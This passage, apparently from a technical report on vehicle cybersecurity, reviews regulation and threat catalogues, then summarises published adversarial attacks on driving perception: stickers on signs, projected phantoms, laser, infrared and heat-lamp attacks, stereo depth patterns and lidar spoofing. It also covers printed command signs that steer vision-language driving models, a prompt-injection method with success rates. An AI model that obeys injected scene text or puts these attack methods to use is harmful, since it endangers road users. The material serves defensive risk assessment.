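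The first concerns the manufacturer, which must have a cyber security management system with defined processes and responsibilities for finding and treating cyber risks. These must cover development, production and the years after production ends, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The manufacturer must keep its risk assessments current, monitor vehicles in use for attacks, and manage risks from suppliers. An approval authority then issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work, and the authority may withdraw the certificate if the reporting or the response is inadequate.

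The second assessment concerns the vehicle type. The manufacturer must:

- carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the parts, their interactions and any external systems
- consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5, and any other relevant risk
- implement the relevant mitigations from Parts B and C, or another appropriate one where those do not fit or are not enough
- test, before approval, that the protections work.

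The regulation does not require the risk assessment to follow ISO/SAE 21434, although Mackay (2021), of General Motors, calls the standard "a safe attestation option".

The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, but it tests only a sample of the protections, focusing on the risks rated high in the TARA. If the TARA overestimates how long an attacker would need, as in the printed-pattern example, the authority might not test the sign-recognition model.

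The manufacturer must notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's technical performance in cybersecurity. Retraining a traffic-sign model could be such a change, but the manufacturer would have to measure the model's accuracy on adversarial inputs to find out, and the regulation does not mention this measurement.

### What Annex 5 covers and what it leaves out

Part A of Annex 5 sorts threats into seven groups, such as back-end servers, communication channels and update procedures. Part B lists mitigations for vehicles, and Part C lists those for everything outside them. The tables link each threat to a numbered measure.

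False messages have the best coverage. Entry 4.1 is the spoofing of messages by impersonation, including V2X and satellite positioning messages. Entry 4.2 is the Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many vehicles, and entry 11.2 is malicious V2X messages. The mitigation for most of these is M10, which requires the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. This stops an outsider without valid keys, but not the owner of a genuine vehicle who uses its keys to report a crash that never happened, because that message is authentic even though its content is false.

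Sensors are covered in much less detail. Entry 16.3 lists interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" without explanation. Its mitigation is M20, security controls for systems with remote access, which would do little against a laser aimed at a sensor from the roadside. Entry 32.1 includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, and its mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access.

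The most useful advice on sensors is to counter manipulated sensor data by comparing data from different sources, which is roughly what sensor fusion does. This advice is in a different row, next to threats such as falsified mileage, where an engineer working on lidar is unlikely to look for it.

Annex 5 has no entry for training data or machine learning models. The closest is 12.3, which covers software that is manipulated before an update, even though the update process is intact. Its mitigation is M16, secure update procedures. If the manufacturer itself trained a model on poisoned images, it would sign the backdoored model and deliver it through a secure update. Entry 27.1, on compromised parts and supplies, could cover a tampered model from a supplier, but its only mitigation is to follow best practices for development.

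One reply to this criticism is that the list does not need to be complete, because the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk". A manufacturer that ignored poisoning because Annex 5 does not mention it would indeed be misreading the regulation. But the grounds for refusing approval explicitly name the Annex 5 threats, whereas an authority must first decide that an unlisted threat was relevant, and two authorities could decide differently.

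The other reply is that evasion is outside the regulation's scope. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer might argue that a sticker on a public sign does not attack any component. This argument seems weak, because Annex 5 includes false satellite signals and the magnet on the gearbox, and neither requires breaking into a computer.

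### Amendments to the list

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists three amendments to Regulation No. 155 since 2021. The 2022 amendment clarified transitional rules, and the 2025 one extended the scope to all motorcycles and similar light vehicles. Only Supplement 2, dated 4 March 2024, was about threats, and it was meant to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing. The examples in the current text are satellite positioning messages, manoeuvre coordination messages and cooperative awareness messages, which vehicles regularly broadcast to share their position and speed. These are all messages, so the amendment did not help with false sensor inputs such as phantom objects.

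In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed further changes to the Annex 5 tables of threats and vehicle mitigations. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) mentions spoofed messages, Sybil attacks, code injection, denial of service, unauthorised access, viruses and malicious messages, all of which already have entries in Annex 5. The proposal's title refers to "operator risks", so the new element may be who faces the threats, for example a company that runs a fleet of driverless vehicles. The summary does not mention training data or AI models.

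### A list for AI and a list for vehicles

MITRE also maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. It divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and it covers much of what Annex 5 leaves out:

- Physical Environment Access: the attacker influences a model through the place where it collects its data, such as a street.
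- Physical Countermeasures: the attacker obtains objects such as printed stickers to mislead the model, or laser pointers to disrupt the sensors.
- Evade AI Model, Training Data Poisoning and Insert Backdoor Trigger: these correspond to evasion, poisoning and the use of a backdoor.

One ATLAS entry covers an attacker who changes the labels that an outside labelling service produces, which applies to the labelling contractor in the earlier discussion of assets. Another describes how an attacker may test an attack once on a copy of the model and then use it on many devices that run the same model, as in a fleet of identical vans.

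ATLAS also labels each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Analysts should be careful about using these labels as feasibility ratings for a vehicle. ATLAS labels evasion as realized, its highest level, but the description refers to malware detectors and biometric logins. It labels attacks through the physical environment only as demonstrated. ATLAS sorts its techniques by the kind of AI they affect and has no category for vehicles.

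According to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026), ATLAS is now updated monthly, and a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and expanded its coverage of language models and AI agents. Most of this new material concerns office software, but some may become relevant to experimental driving systems with vision-language models, because ATLAS covers instructions hidden in text or images that a model takes in.

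Auto-ISAC, the vehicle industry's group for sharing information about cyber threats, launched the industry's own list, the Automotive Threat Matrix, in March 2024 (Auto-ISAC, 2024). It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attacker behaviour. Mackay presented the plan in 2021, noting that risk assessment under ISO/SAE 21434 needed a model of how attackers behave towards vehicles.

The matrix has 14 tactics. *Cybersecurity Preparedness Through Collaboration* (Francy, Thompson and Garback, 2026) shows how to apply it to a known software flaw. An attacker uses the flaw to force a connection back to an insecure protocol, then listens to the network and finds unprotected passwords. Each of these three steps has its own number in the matrix, so a supplier and a manufacturer can be sure they mean the same thing. This is a good example of a conventional attack, but it does not involve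 AI.

Auto-ISAC's *Automotive Threat Matrix* bases its entries on real-world observations, such as validated attacks on vehicles and reproducible, peer-reviewed research. This keeps out speculation and lets an analyst point to evidence for each entry. It also excludes attacks that nobody has yet shown on a vehicle, which probably include many of the poisoning attacks described in research.

### Three attacks in every list

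The table below shows where three attacks fit in each catalogue. In the first, false laser returns create a phantom car. In the second, a false V2X message reports that a car ahead is braking. In the third, poisoned training images plant a backdoor in the sign-recognition model. The placements in the Automotive Threat Matrix are inferred from its purpose and from a heading in Mackay's 2021 sketch, not from individual entries.

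| Catalogue | Phantom car (sensor) | False braking message (radio) | Backdoor in the sign model (training data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, and CAPEC patterns under the same category | Spoofing | Spoofing, but a poor fit if the sender uses its own genuine identity | Tampering |
| Annex 5, threats | 16.3 in general terms; 32.1 at a stretch | 4.1 and 11.2; 4.2 if the attacker invents several cars | No entry; 12.3 and 27.1 are closest |
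| Annex 5, mitigations | Remote access controls; access protection | Checks that messages are authentic | Secure updates; development best practices |
| MITRE's ATLAS | Physical Environment Access, Physical Countermeasures | Apparently nothing specific to V2X | Training Data Poisoning, Insert Backdoor Trigger |
| Auto-ISAC's Automotive Threat Matrix | Probably "Manipulate environment" | Probably "Manipulate environment" or "Initial access" | No obvious place |

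Annex 5 and ATLAS complement each other well, because Annex 5 covers radio messages thoroughly but omits training data, and ATLAS does the reverse. An analyst who uses both has at least a starting point for each attack. Almost every catalogue has an entry for the phantom car, but no list with legal force links it to a defence that would work.

A manufacturer must cover Annex 5 in its assessment to get approval under Regulation No. 155, but it can leave out ATLAS. Adding evasion and poisoning to Annex 5, even in wording as brief as that of entry 16.3, would therefore probably change manufacturers' assessments more than any number of new ATLAS entries.

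### The EU AI Act and Regulation No. 185

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model fail. These requirements do not apply directly to vehicles, which Annex I lists among the products that already have their own approval laws. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle approval laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

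The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Omnibus law had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These dates don't determine when a vehicle manufacturer must protect its sign model from poisoning, because that duty applies only once the Commission has put it into type-approval law. The wording "take into account" also gives the Commission some freedom over how much of Article 15 to include.

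UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems. The expert group responsible for it has asked for a mandate to amend it in at least two rounds, with final drafts by January 2029. The summary of the request on GlobalAutoRegs does not mention attacks on AI, although the group could consider proposals for new provisions. The request also leaves unclear whether the existing text covers such attacks, so manufacturers cannot assume that approval under Regulation No. 185 makes up for what Annex 5 leaves out.

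## Attacks on cameras and on systems that read road text

Annex 5 covers cameras only in general terms, so an analyst rating a camera attack relies mostly on published experiments. In these experiments, the attacker changes an object in the scene, projects an image, shines light into the lens, damages its cover, or puts up a written command for a model that can read text. The success rates are often high, but each applies to one model, one range of distances and one kind of test. An analyst who copies only the percentage into a TARA will probably get the feasibility rating wrong.

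### Why a small pattern can change the output

A network computes the score for each label from a very large number of small contributions. If an attacker adds a small pattern $\delta$ to an image with $n$ pixels, the score $s$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

where $w_i$ is how strongly the score reacts to pixel $i$. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, each $w_i$ is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel's brightness changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the total is typically around 0.01. If the attacker brightens or darkens each pixel according to the sign of $w_i$, all the contributions add up and the total is 1. That is a hundred times as much from changes of the same size, which is why dirt on a sign does less damage than a designed pattern. Real networks are not linear, but attackers can take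 a small step, recalculate the $w_i$ and take another.

On a street, an attacker can't alter every pixel. They can cover part of one object, so the change there has to be stronger and therefore visible. They also do not know exactly where the camera will be. The usual formulation takes both problems into account:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\; J\big(f(x + T_x(M \cdot \delta)),\, y\big)$$

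The mask $M$ is 1 where the pattern may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the pattern on the sign. The transformation $T_x$ scales and tilts the pattern to match how the sign appears in image $x$. The loss $J$ measures how far the model's output $f$ is from the true label $y$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over $X$, a set of images of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. The attacker looks for the pattern with the largest average loss, even if another pattern would work better from one spot.

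### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known example comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a stop sign to receive a particular wrong label $y^*$, such as "Speed Limit 45". They therefore minimised the distance to that label instead of maximising the distance to the true one, and added two terms:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\; J\big(f(x + T_x(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

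The first term penalises strong patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to fooling the model. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The images in $X$ include real photographs of signs as well as artificially altered copies, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. The mask has the shape of graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

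This was a white-box attack on two classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the driving test, a phone in a car travelling at up to 32 km/h recorded video from about 76 metres away until the car passed the sign. The classifier labelled every tenth frame.

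| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary test | Driving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with a faint pattern over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti lettering | American | 67% | – |
| Black and white stickers in an abstract pattern | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| The same type of sticker | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These figures count an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label, so they understate some of the attacks. The German classifier did not give the target label in three of the 15 positions, but in one of those it output "Keep Right", which is nearly as bad for a van that should stop. The graffiti lettering worked every time from 4.6 metres outwards and failed only at about 3 metres or closer, where a car should already have braked.

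However, the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it, a step no vehicle can rely on. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign in view, the American classifier returned the chosen label in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% and 100%, respectively.

A vehicle also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene, and researchers disagreed early on about whether the altered signs could fool detectors. Another group tested the signs using data that the sticker researchers had shared, and reported its result in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool the YOLO detector. Neither side tested a production car, which may also use a map or several camera frames before it acts.

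An obvious defence is adversarial training, in which developers include attacked images in the training data:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\delta}\; J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the pattern that causes the most error. In the outer part, the developer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to keep the error small even for that pattern. This helps only against the kinds of pattern that the inner search covers, so training on stickers does not necessarily protect against projected light. The test also has to use an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs a new pattern against it, because resistance to old patterns is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

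Checking for consistency over time does not help much against stickers, because they appear in every frame. The map check from the TARA example would be more useful.

### Projected and displayed images

A phantom is an image that a driving system mistakes for a real object, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested phantoms on two commercial driver assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the Tesla Model X, the latter with two generations of computer hardware. When they added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road.

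The exact duration is a little uncertain. According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), the image had to appear for 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably, while an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye. Both accounts could be right if the shorter image fooled the Tesla only sometimes. Most passers-by would probably not notice an image of either duration. The tested cars are several generations old, so the result is better evidence about the type of attack than about a current Tesla.

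An earlier *Phantom of the ADAS* paper described delivering the image without going near the scene, either from a drone that carries a portable projector or on a hacked internet-connected billboard. In a TARA, the attack-vector method would rate the two very differently, even though the camera receives much the same picture. Hacking the billboard is a network attack, but on a computer that the vehicle manufacturer does not own and probably has not included in the assessment.

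Checking for consistency over time is a more promising defence here. At 30 frames per second, a 125-millisecond phantom appears in about four frames. A van at 50 km/h that waits one second before accepting a new sign travels 14 metres. This delay is acceptable for a stop sign that is visible from far away, but not for a child who runs out between parked cars. An attacker who knows the rule can also leave the phantom on the billboard for longer, although more people might then notice it.

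The other defence is to look for signs that the object is not real. RSA Conference's *Securing Tesla and Mobileye from Split-Second Phantom Attacks* announces a countermeasure with four neural networks that assess whether a detected object is authentic. Such networks could check for depth, which a projected pedestrian lacks, and for context, since a road sign does not belong in the corner of a soft drink advertisement. An adaptive attacker would have to satisfy all the checks at once, which is harder than fooling one detector but not impossible. For example, a flat image of a road sign has almost the right depth because real road signs are also flat.

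### Light aimed at the camera

Traffic-light recognition is an attractive target for light attacks because it depends on the colour of a few pixels, and lidar cannot check the colour. Many cameras read out their image row by row, so a laser that flickers during the readout tints some rows and leaves others unchanged, producing a coloured band across the image. If the band covers the traffic light, the model may classify red as green or fail to detect the light.

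A van that misreads red as green may drive into crossing traffic, while one that misreads green as red stops for no reason, so an analyst should rate the two damage scenarios separately. The attacker has to keep the beam on a small lens that is moving towards them, which limits the window of opportunity. Defenders can look for the band, since a real traffic light doesn't colour the sky next to it. Developers can also check which of the three lamps is lit, because the red and green lamps are in different places.

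Attacks that use infrared light are harder to notice. Most cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but some automated vehicles use cameras without this filter to see better in the dark. An attacker can shine infrared light on a road sign to change how it looks to these cameras but not to people nearby. A filter would stop this attack but worsen night vision.

An attacker with access to the car can tamper with the camera lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) used an inconspicuous dotted sticker on the camera to affect how the model labels an object, without anyone touching the object. For a feasibility rating, this is nearly the opposite of a sticker on a sign, because it reaches one vehicle instead of all passing ones but goes wherever that vehicle goes.

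### Stripes that mislead depth estimates

A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. From this shift $d$ (the disparity), it calculates the depth

$$z = \frac{f \cdot B}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. To find the right shift, the software compares small areas of the two images and chooses the $d$ with the lowest matching cost $C(x,d)$. If the surface has a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels, several shifts fit about equally well:

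$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\,d+ns) \quad \text{for any whole number } n$$

For example, with a camera that has $f = 1000$ pixels and $B = 0.3$ metres, a car 10 metres ahead has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may calculate a disparity of 20 pixels and place the car 15 metres away, or 40 pixels and place it 7.5 metres away. The first error delays braking and the second can cause unnecessary braking.

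In practice, a small patch needs more than a repeated pattern to mislead a stereo depth model. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) added patterns to recorded street images and measured the effect on the model RAFT-Stereo. A patch 7 metres away with a simple repeated pattern appeared at 7.1 metres, so the attack practically failed. Adding regular horizontal gaps to the pattern raised the apparent distance to 7.2 metres, vertical gaps raised it to 12.7, and both together raised it to 14.1.

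This grid was still weak close to the camera, where a wrong distance is most dangerous. Xing and colleagues therefore optimised the shape of the gaps together with the pattern, for a patch of about 0.9 by 1.3 metres at a distance of 5 metres. They aimed for a disparity of zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. The printed patch also misled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

*PatchHunter*, the attack in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), uses pattern features such as repeated blocks and hollow areas instead of optimising each pixel. In the physical test, a small unmanned vehicle with two cameras 1.8 metres above the ground, about as high as on an SUV, drove towards the patches until it was 2 metres away. The cameras took about 144 image pairs per test. The vehicle had no lidar, so the reference distances were also estimated from images.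 This makes small errors hard to interpret, but matters less if the attack makes an object seem several metres further away.

Other researchers cover a whole car instead of adding a patch. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes a camouflage against systems that estimate depth from a single camera, designed to work from any viewpoint. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to blend the car into the background for stereo systems. An attacker has to repaint or wrap a car and leave it where other vehicles will approach it, which takes more effort than putting up a poster and is easier to trace.

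In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that stripes and similar patterns mislead both conventional stereo algorithms and AI models. In one of the driving tests, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the vehicle then appeared close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement gives no success rates or distances, so the result supports listing the attack path but not giving it a precise feasibility rating.

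Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that the same error can happen without an attacker, for example because of a striped fence. ISO 21448 covers the error caused by the fence and ISO/SAE 21434 covers the projector attack, but one fix could help with both. The Florida team changed the conventional algorithm so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids the wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site.

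This seems a better approach than training on more striped images, because the ambiguity comes from the geometry and not from a gap in the training data. But recognising a repeated pattern does not give the correct distance, so the vehicle may still need radar, lidar or another clue to find it.

Light can also create false depth readings. *DoubleStar* (2022) combined the weakness in stereo matching with lens flare, the bright spots that appear when strong light reflects inside a lens. If the software matches a spot in one image with a spot in the other, it calculates a distance to an object that does not exist.

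Another group scratched the transparent cover in front of the camera, so that lights in the scene leave streaks in the picture. A second, undamaged camera may not reveal the problem. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera and found that damage to one view can be enough to corrupt the combined depth estimate.

The two image-cleaning methods in the test removed only part of the depth error, leaving roughly 30% to 45% of it by day. One of them also removed real lights, including the headlights of the vehicle the system was supposed to locate, which made that vehicle less distinct. Such a defence can itself create a safety problem, so the manufacturer also has to test it on images that have not been attacked.

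*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* also tested adversarial training against an adaptive attack that was optimised separately for each retrained model. It measured each model's error without an attack and how much the attack increased it. Both measurements matter because a model that overestimates every distance by two metres might change little under attack and still be unsuitable for driving.

### Heat sources and thermal cameras

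Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation from warm objects, which makes people visible at night and in fog. The cameras turn small temperature differences into a picture with far fewer brightness levels than the sensor can measure. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weaknesses in this processing. They used a 20-dollar ceramic terrarium heat lamp that reaches 240°C. People can't see its radiation or feel its heat from more than about a metre away.

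The first weakness affects contrast. Under certain conditions the camera spreads the available brightness evenly between the coldest and the hottest point, so that an object's brightness is roughly

$$I_{\text{out}} = \alpha \cdot \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}} \cdot 255$$

Here $I$ is the object's measured intensity and $\alpha$ is a constant for the camera. For example, if intensities in the scene range from 10 to 40, a pedestrian who measures 34 is 80% of the way up the range. If a lamp that measures 240 comes into view, the same pedestrian drops to about 10% and nearly disappears into the background. The lamp doesn't have to be near the pedestrian.

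In the laboratory, a lamp 2 metres from the camera reduced the pedestrian's brightness by 91%, and one 20 metres away reduced it by 50%. The researchers then added the effect to a public set of thermal driving images and tested three detectors. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections. With a lamp at 150°C, all three detectors scored below 0.1 for pedestrians. The result is more informative for the detector that scored 0.73 without an attack, because the other two had scored only 0.35 and 0.30.

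The second weakness is in calibration. The cameras recalibrate every few minutes, and if a hot object is in view at the time, the recalibration removes part of its heat as if it were sensor noise. After the object has gone, a mark remains in the image until the next recalibration. An attacker could shape the lamp like a person and place it in view of a car waiting at a traffic light, and the car might detect a false pedestrian minutes later on another street.

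This would be hard to investigate afterwards, because the cause would no longer be at the scene. But the timing is less certain than Bhupathiraju and colleagues' estimate suggests. They give a chance of about 83% for a two-minute traffic light and a camera that recalibrates every minute. With the 30-second exposure from their own laboratory tests, the same formula gives more than 100%, so the estimate is better treated as a rough guide than as a probability.

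The third weakness is that heat from a strong source reflects inside the lens and produces a second image on the opposite side of the picture. In ordinary cameras such reflections are usually simple polygons, but thermal lenses preserve the shape of the source. A human-shaped lamp at the roadside can therefore make a human figure appear in the picture of the lane.

In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attacks made the system miss pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and detect false obstacles in up to 91%. These are maximum rates, not averages across roads and cameras. Two fusion models that combine thermal and ordinary cameras were also vulnerable, losing 45% of their detection score.

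Bhupathiraju and colleagues also changed the signal processing to detect and suppress these effects. With their correction, the contrast attack reduced the pedestrian score by 4% instead of 50%, and they report that it removed all the false marks and reflections in their outdoor tests. An attacker who knows the correction might look for a heat source weak enough to stay below the correction's threshold, but such a source would have less effect.

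Correcting the processing does not protect against heat patterns on people or objects. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, mentions a board of light bulbs, costing about 5 dollars, that reduced a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video. This kind of attack requires less knowledge of the camera but more control over the scene. The survey observes that vehicles often give thermal detections more weight when visibility is poor for ordinary cameras, so the attack would be most effective on a dark or foggy night.

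### Signs that give orders

The attacks described so far make a model misjudge what is there or how far away it is. A vision-language model can also see everything correctly and still do the wrong thing because it follows an instruction in the picture. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on drones and on two driving tasks, using printed commands placed in the scene.

One of the driving tasks used DriveLM, an experimental system that takes six camera images, answers a series of questions about them and then chooses an action such as braking. The study assumes a black-box attacker who can query the model beforehand and knows its task and standing instructions. This attacker is stronger than someone who just holds up a sign, but the study argues that these instructions often become known through product documentation or leaks.

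A sign with an obvious command does not always work. In one example, a sign with the word "Proceed" failed to move a car that was waiting for pedestrians, but the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. Burbano and colleagues therefore searched in two stages. In the first, a language model suggested short commands, a program placed them in several images, and the results went back to the language model so that it could suggest better ones. This produced a list of ten phrases. In the second stage, an optimiser tried combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, kept the most successful ones and looked for more like them. In symbols, it looked for

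$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^t\big]$$

where $g$ places a sign with the properties $\pi$ into image $I_i$, $p$ is the system's own text prompt, and $y_i^t$ is the action the attacker wants. The expression counts the images in which the attack works. Like the average in the sticker formula, it favours a sign that works from many viewpoints over one that is perfect for a single picture.

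On the images the researchers used to design the signs, the attack on DriveLM succeeded in 81.8% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model and in 54.7% with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with openly available parameters. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action on new DriveLM images and in photographs from a miniature car.

| Test | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
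|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Miniature car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the new DriveLM images even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The results also varied so much that the ranges with and without the sign overlap, so the sign may not have affected InternVL, whereas it clearly affected GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition, so a newer model that recognises text even better is not necessarily safer.

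In the miniature car test, GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but recommended driving on because the sign suggested that this was safe. Checking only whether the model had detected the obstacle would not have revealed the failure.

In a comparison where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, GPT-4o followed phrases from the list in 66% of cases with plain colours such as black and white, and in 84% with optimised colours. An attacker who copies a published phrase and has a printer would therefore score close to zero points, as with the printed pattern. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, and could be less obvious to some passers-by.

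The conditions in these experiments differed greatly from those of a car in traffic. The DriveLM tests used recorded street images with a sign added digitally, and each test ended with the chosen action, so they do not show what the car would have done next. Both models were general-purpose and had no special training for driving. The miniature car drove indoors with a second one as its obstacle, and the reported rates come from photographs taken in different positions and light. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the sign instead of leaving a blank one, so a small part of the effect could come from the board rather than the words. The decisions steered a moving vehicle in only one of the study's tests, a simulation of a drone, which landed on the wrong roof in 92% of runs.

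Burbano and colleagues propose defences but do not test any. A filter could remove text from the images, but the vehicle would then also miss a road worker's handwritten "stop". Authentication works for a household robot with a few known users, but a vehicle on a public street may have to follow instructions from strangers. Developers could train the model to ignore suspicious commands, but an adaptive attacker could run the two-stage search again on the retrained model.

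They conclude that the vehicle has to decide whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. For the instruction "proceed", a manufacturer could do part of this without a language model, by letting a separate emergency brake with its own radar overrule the command when something is in the way. The brake would not help against a sign that tells an unoccupied delivery van to turn left into a quiet side street, where there is nothing to hit but somebody may be waiting to steal the parcels.

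## Attacks on lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors

An emergency brake that can overrule a misled camera system still depends on its own sensor, which can also be attacked. Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors send out a signal and calculate distance from its echo. An attacker can add a false echo or drown out a real one. The danger depends mostly on the sensor model and on how the vehicle responds when its sensor readings conflict.

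### How a false delay becomes a false distance

A lidar calculates the distance to an object as

$$d = \frac{c \cdot t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the delay of the echo. It divides by two because the light travels there and back. A car 20 metres ahead returns the pulse after about 133 nanoseconds. If the lidar instead registers a stronger pulse that arrives after 200 nanoseconds, it places the car 30 metres away. An error of 67 billionths of a second has added 10 metres.

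The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions to produce a point cloud, which a detector searches for groups of points shaped like cars or people. An attacker who wants to add a phantom object therefore has to make the sensor register false points and make the detector classify them as an object.

*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2021 survey, describes an experiment in which a delayed copy of the signal from a wall made a lidar detect ghost walls at the wrong distance. However, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) points out that a replayed echo cannot create an object closer than the attacker's device. To create a closer object, the attacker has to know in advance when and in which direction the lidar will fire.

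*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) blindly tried several patterns of false points on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, but none produced an obstacle. A real car about 7 metres ahead returns many more points than these patterns contained, over a much wider angle. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) considered an attacker who does not know the detection model and wants to create a phantom obstacle 5 to 8 metres ahead. At 60 km/h a vehicle covers 8 metres in about half a second, so it has little time to check whether the obstacle is real before braking hard.

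### Hiding a real object

An attack that hides a pedestrian from a van may keep it from braking, while one that makes it brake for nothing may cause a rear-end collision. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues observed that earlier attacks mainly made the detection model perform worse. Their Physical Removal Attack instead deletes the pedestrian's lidar points before the detector receives them.

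The attacker's laser overwrites the real echoes from a pedestrian so that the points move either very far away or closer than the lidar's minimum distance. No points remain where the pedestrian is standing. Adversarial training of the detector would not help, because the detector is working correctly on a point cloud that doesn't contain the pedestrian.

According to Sato and colleagues, the moving tests of Cao and colleagues reached at most 5 km/h, at a range of up to 10 metres. A vehicle covers 10 metres in about seven seconds at 5 km/h, but in 0.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, an attack with this range would therefore begin long after the vehicle should have detected the pedestrian and started braking.

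### A test at 60 km/h from 110 metres

Sato and colleagues placed an attack device beside a straight, flat private road, with a pedestrian 10 metres in front of the device and 2 metres from the lane. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards them, starting 110 metres from the device. The device located the lidar by the infrared light that every lidar emits, and tracked it automatically. Aiming was a large part of the difficulty, since an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres.

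To hide the pedestrian, the attack floods the lidar with rapid pulses, so that random false distances replace the real echoes. The attacker doesn't need to know when the lidar fires. This attack was tested on a Livox Horizon. A more targeted version was used on a Hesai AT128, which has an additional protection called pulse fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The columns without an attack are calculated from the reported detection rates.

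| Distance to pedestrian | Time left at 60 km/h | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 3.6–4.2 s | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 3.0–3.6 s | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 2.4–3.0 s | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
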